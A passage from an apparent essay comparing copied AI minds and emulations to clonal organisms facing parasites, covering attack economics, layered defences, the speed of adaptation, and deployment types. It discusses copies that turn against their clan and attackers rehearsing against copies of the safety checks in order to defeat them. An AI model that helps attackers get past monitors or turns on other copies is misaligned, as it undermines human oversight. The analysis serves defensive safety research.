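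Hanson gives a reason to expect a smaller prize. Enslaving an emulation will bring little profit if competition drives wages down close to the cost of running one. Suppose it costs $100 a day to run a copy whose work earns $120. A pirate who pays for the hardware makes only $20 a day, but one who also hijacks the owner's hardware makes the full $120. The prize therefore depends partly on how easy it is to steal computing time, a question Eckersley and Sandberg considered very important. Hanson treats a world where computers are harder to secure as a variation on his main scenario, so his picture of large, prosperous clans may depend on defenders doing fairly well.

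Large populations can also pay for better protection. If a clan spends 1% of its income on security, its security budget grows with its income, and the research it funds protects every member. A small clan may attract fewer attackers but can afford much less protection.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives some support to this more hopeful view. Today, mass attacks on a given target typically all fail or all succeed. Lohn considers what would happen if the attackers were intelligent enough to vary their attempts or learn from them, and finds that small improvements in defence can compensate for a much larger attack. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If an attack must pass k independent defences and each stops 90% of attempts, the expected number of successes in N attempts is

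N × 0.1ᵏ

Adding one more defence cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts.

This works only if the defences fail independently. Ten identical copies that check each other's decisions may provide little more protection than one, because whatever deceives the first may deceive the rest. Copied minds would therefore benefit from different kinds of checks, such as ordinary software, human reviewers or an unrelated mind. An attacker with copies of all the defences could still rehearse against them and learn to defeat them one at a time.

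### When one copy turns against the others

Unlike a plant stem infected with rust, a corrupted or discontented copy might help an attacker find its relatives' weaknesses. It may know which arguments persuade it and which memories upset it, and the others started with the same memories. It could also approach them easily if, as Hanson expects, emulations trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins.

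People often don't know what would deceive them, so a copy may have limited insight into its own weaknesses. Whatever it does know could also help the clan defend itself. The tests and short working lives that Shulman describes are meant to keep copies loyal, but they might not stop an attacker who could corrupt a copy within a single working day. Hanson also doubts that shared values guarantee good coordination, and he points out that a clan would still need protection against other clans, which would have no loyalty to it.

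A current language model could in principle search for its own weaknesses by experimenting on other copies of itself. It is an open question whether it would do this better than a different model of similar ability. Researchers could test this by giving both models the same number of attempts to make a copy fail, then comparing how many of their attacks work on fresh copies.

### Short-lived and lasting safety

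A new mind could be safe for a period after launch because no attackers have adapted to it yet. The length of that period depends more on how much attackers search for weaknesses than on how much time passes. For public language models it may be only hours or days, judging from how long experts have taken to break their safeguards.

Emulations' speed could further shorten the time attackers need to find a method that works on a whole clan. Suppose the search would take an average of 200 years at human speed. If the attackers run 1,000 times faster, they do 1,000 years of searching in one calendar year, and the chance that they find no such method that year is e^(−5), or less than 1%. Defenders who run equally fast can also respond sooner, so speed need not favor the attackers. But humans who depend on the clan's work would have much less time to prepare for its failure.

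Lasting safety would have to come from a defence that doesn't weaken as attackers search for flaws, such as denying them any access or repairing weaknesses faster than they can exploit them. Eckersley thought developers might have to study an advanced AI for years before they could be confident of its behaviour under attack, or only for months if methods that worked on one system also worked on others. Uniformity is an advantage here because one such study could cover every identical copy.

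Developers could also keep replacing the mind with new versions before attackers fully adapt. This resembles the advantage that the Red Queen hypothesis attributes to sex. It would help only if each version differed from the last in the weaknesses that attackers use. Small updates to the same underlying model might leave those weaknesses in place, while a completely new model would require defenders to redo much of their testing.

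The following table compares several deployments with the biological cases they most resemble. All these matches are inferences.

| Deployment | What outside attackers can practise on | Closest biological case |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of AI that only its developer uses | Almost nothing | Knotweed in Britain |
| Emulations on a disconnected network | Nothing, unless someone steals a copy | Knotweed in Britain |
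| Public language model that its developer runs | Replies to their own messages | Clone in its native range, with people tending it |
| Language model with published weights | As many copies as they can run | Clone in its native range |
| Emulated clan that works for many employers | Copies at work, and perhaps stolen ones | Clone in its native range |

A language model has few outside attackers before its public release, but release exposes it to all of them almost at once. In the New Zealand lakes, parasites took years to adapt to a snail clone after it became common. A popular model's attackers don't need to evolve first, though its developer can also respond in ways a snail can't.

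The comparison with knotweed probably makes the first two deployments look safer than they are. The first psyllids that biologists released against knotweed apparently could not survive British winters, whereas someone who stole an isolated mind could practise attacking it on any suitable hardware. In that respect, isolated minds are more like Asia's rubber trees, whose health depends largely on leaf blight not arriving.
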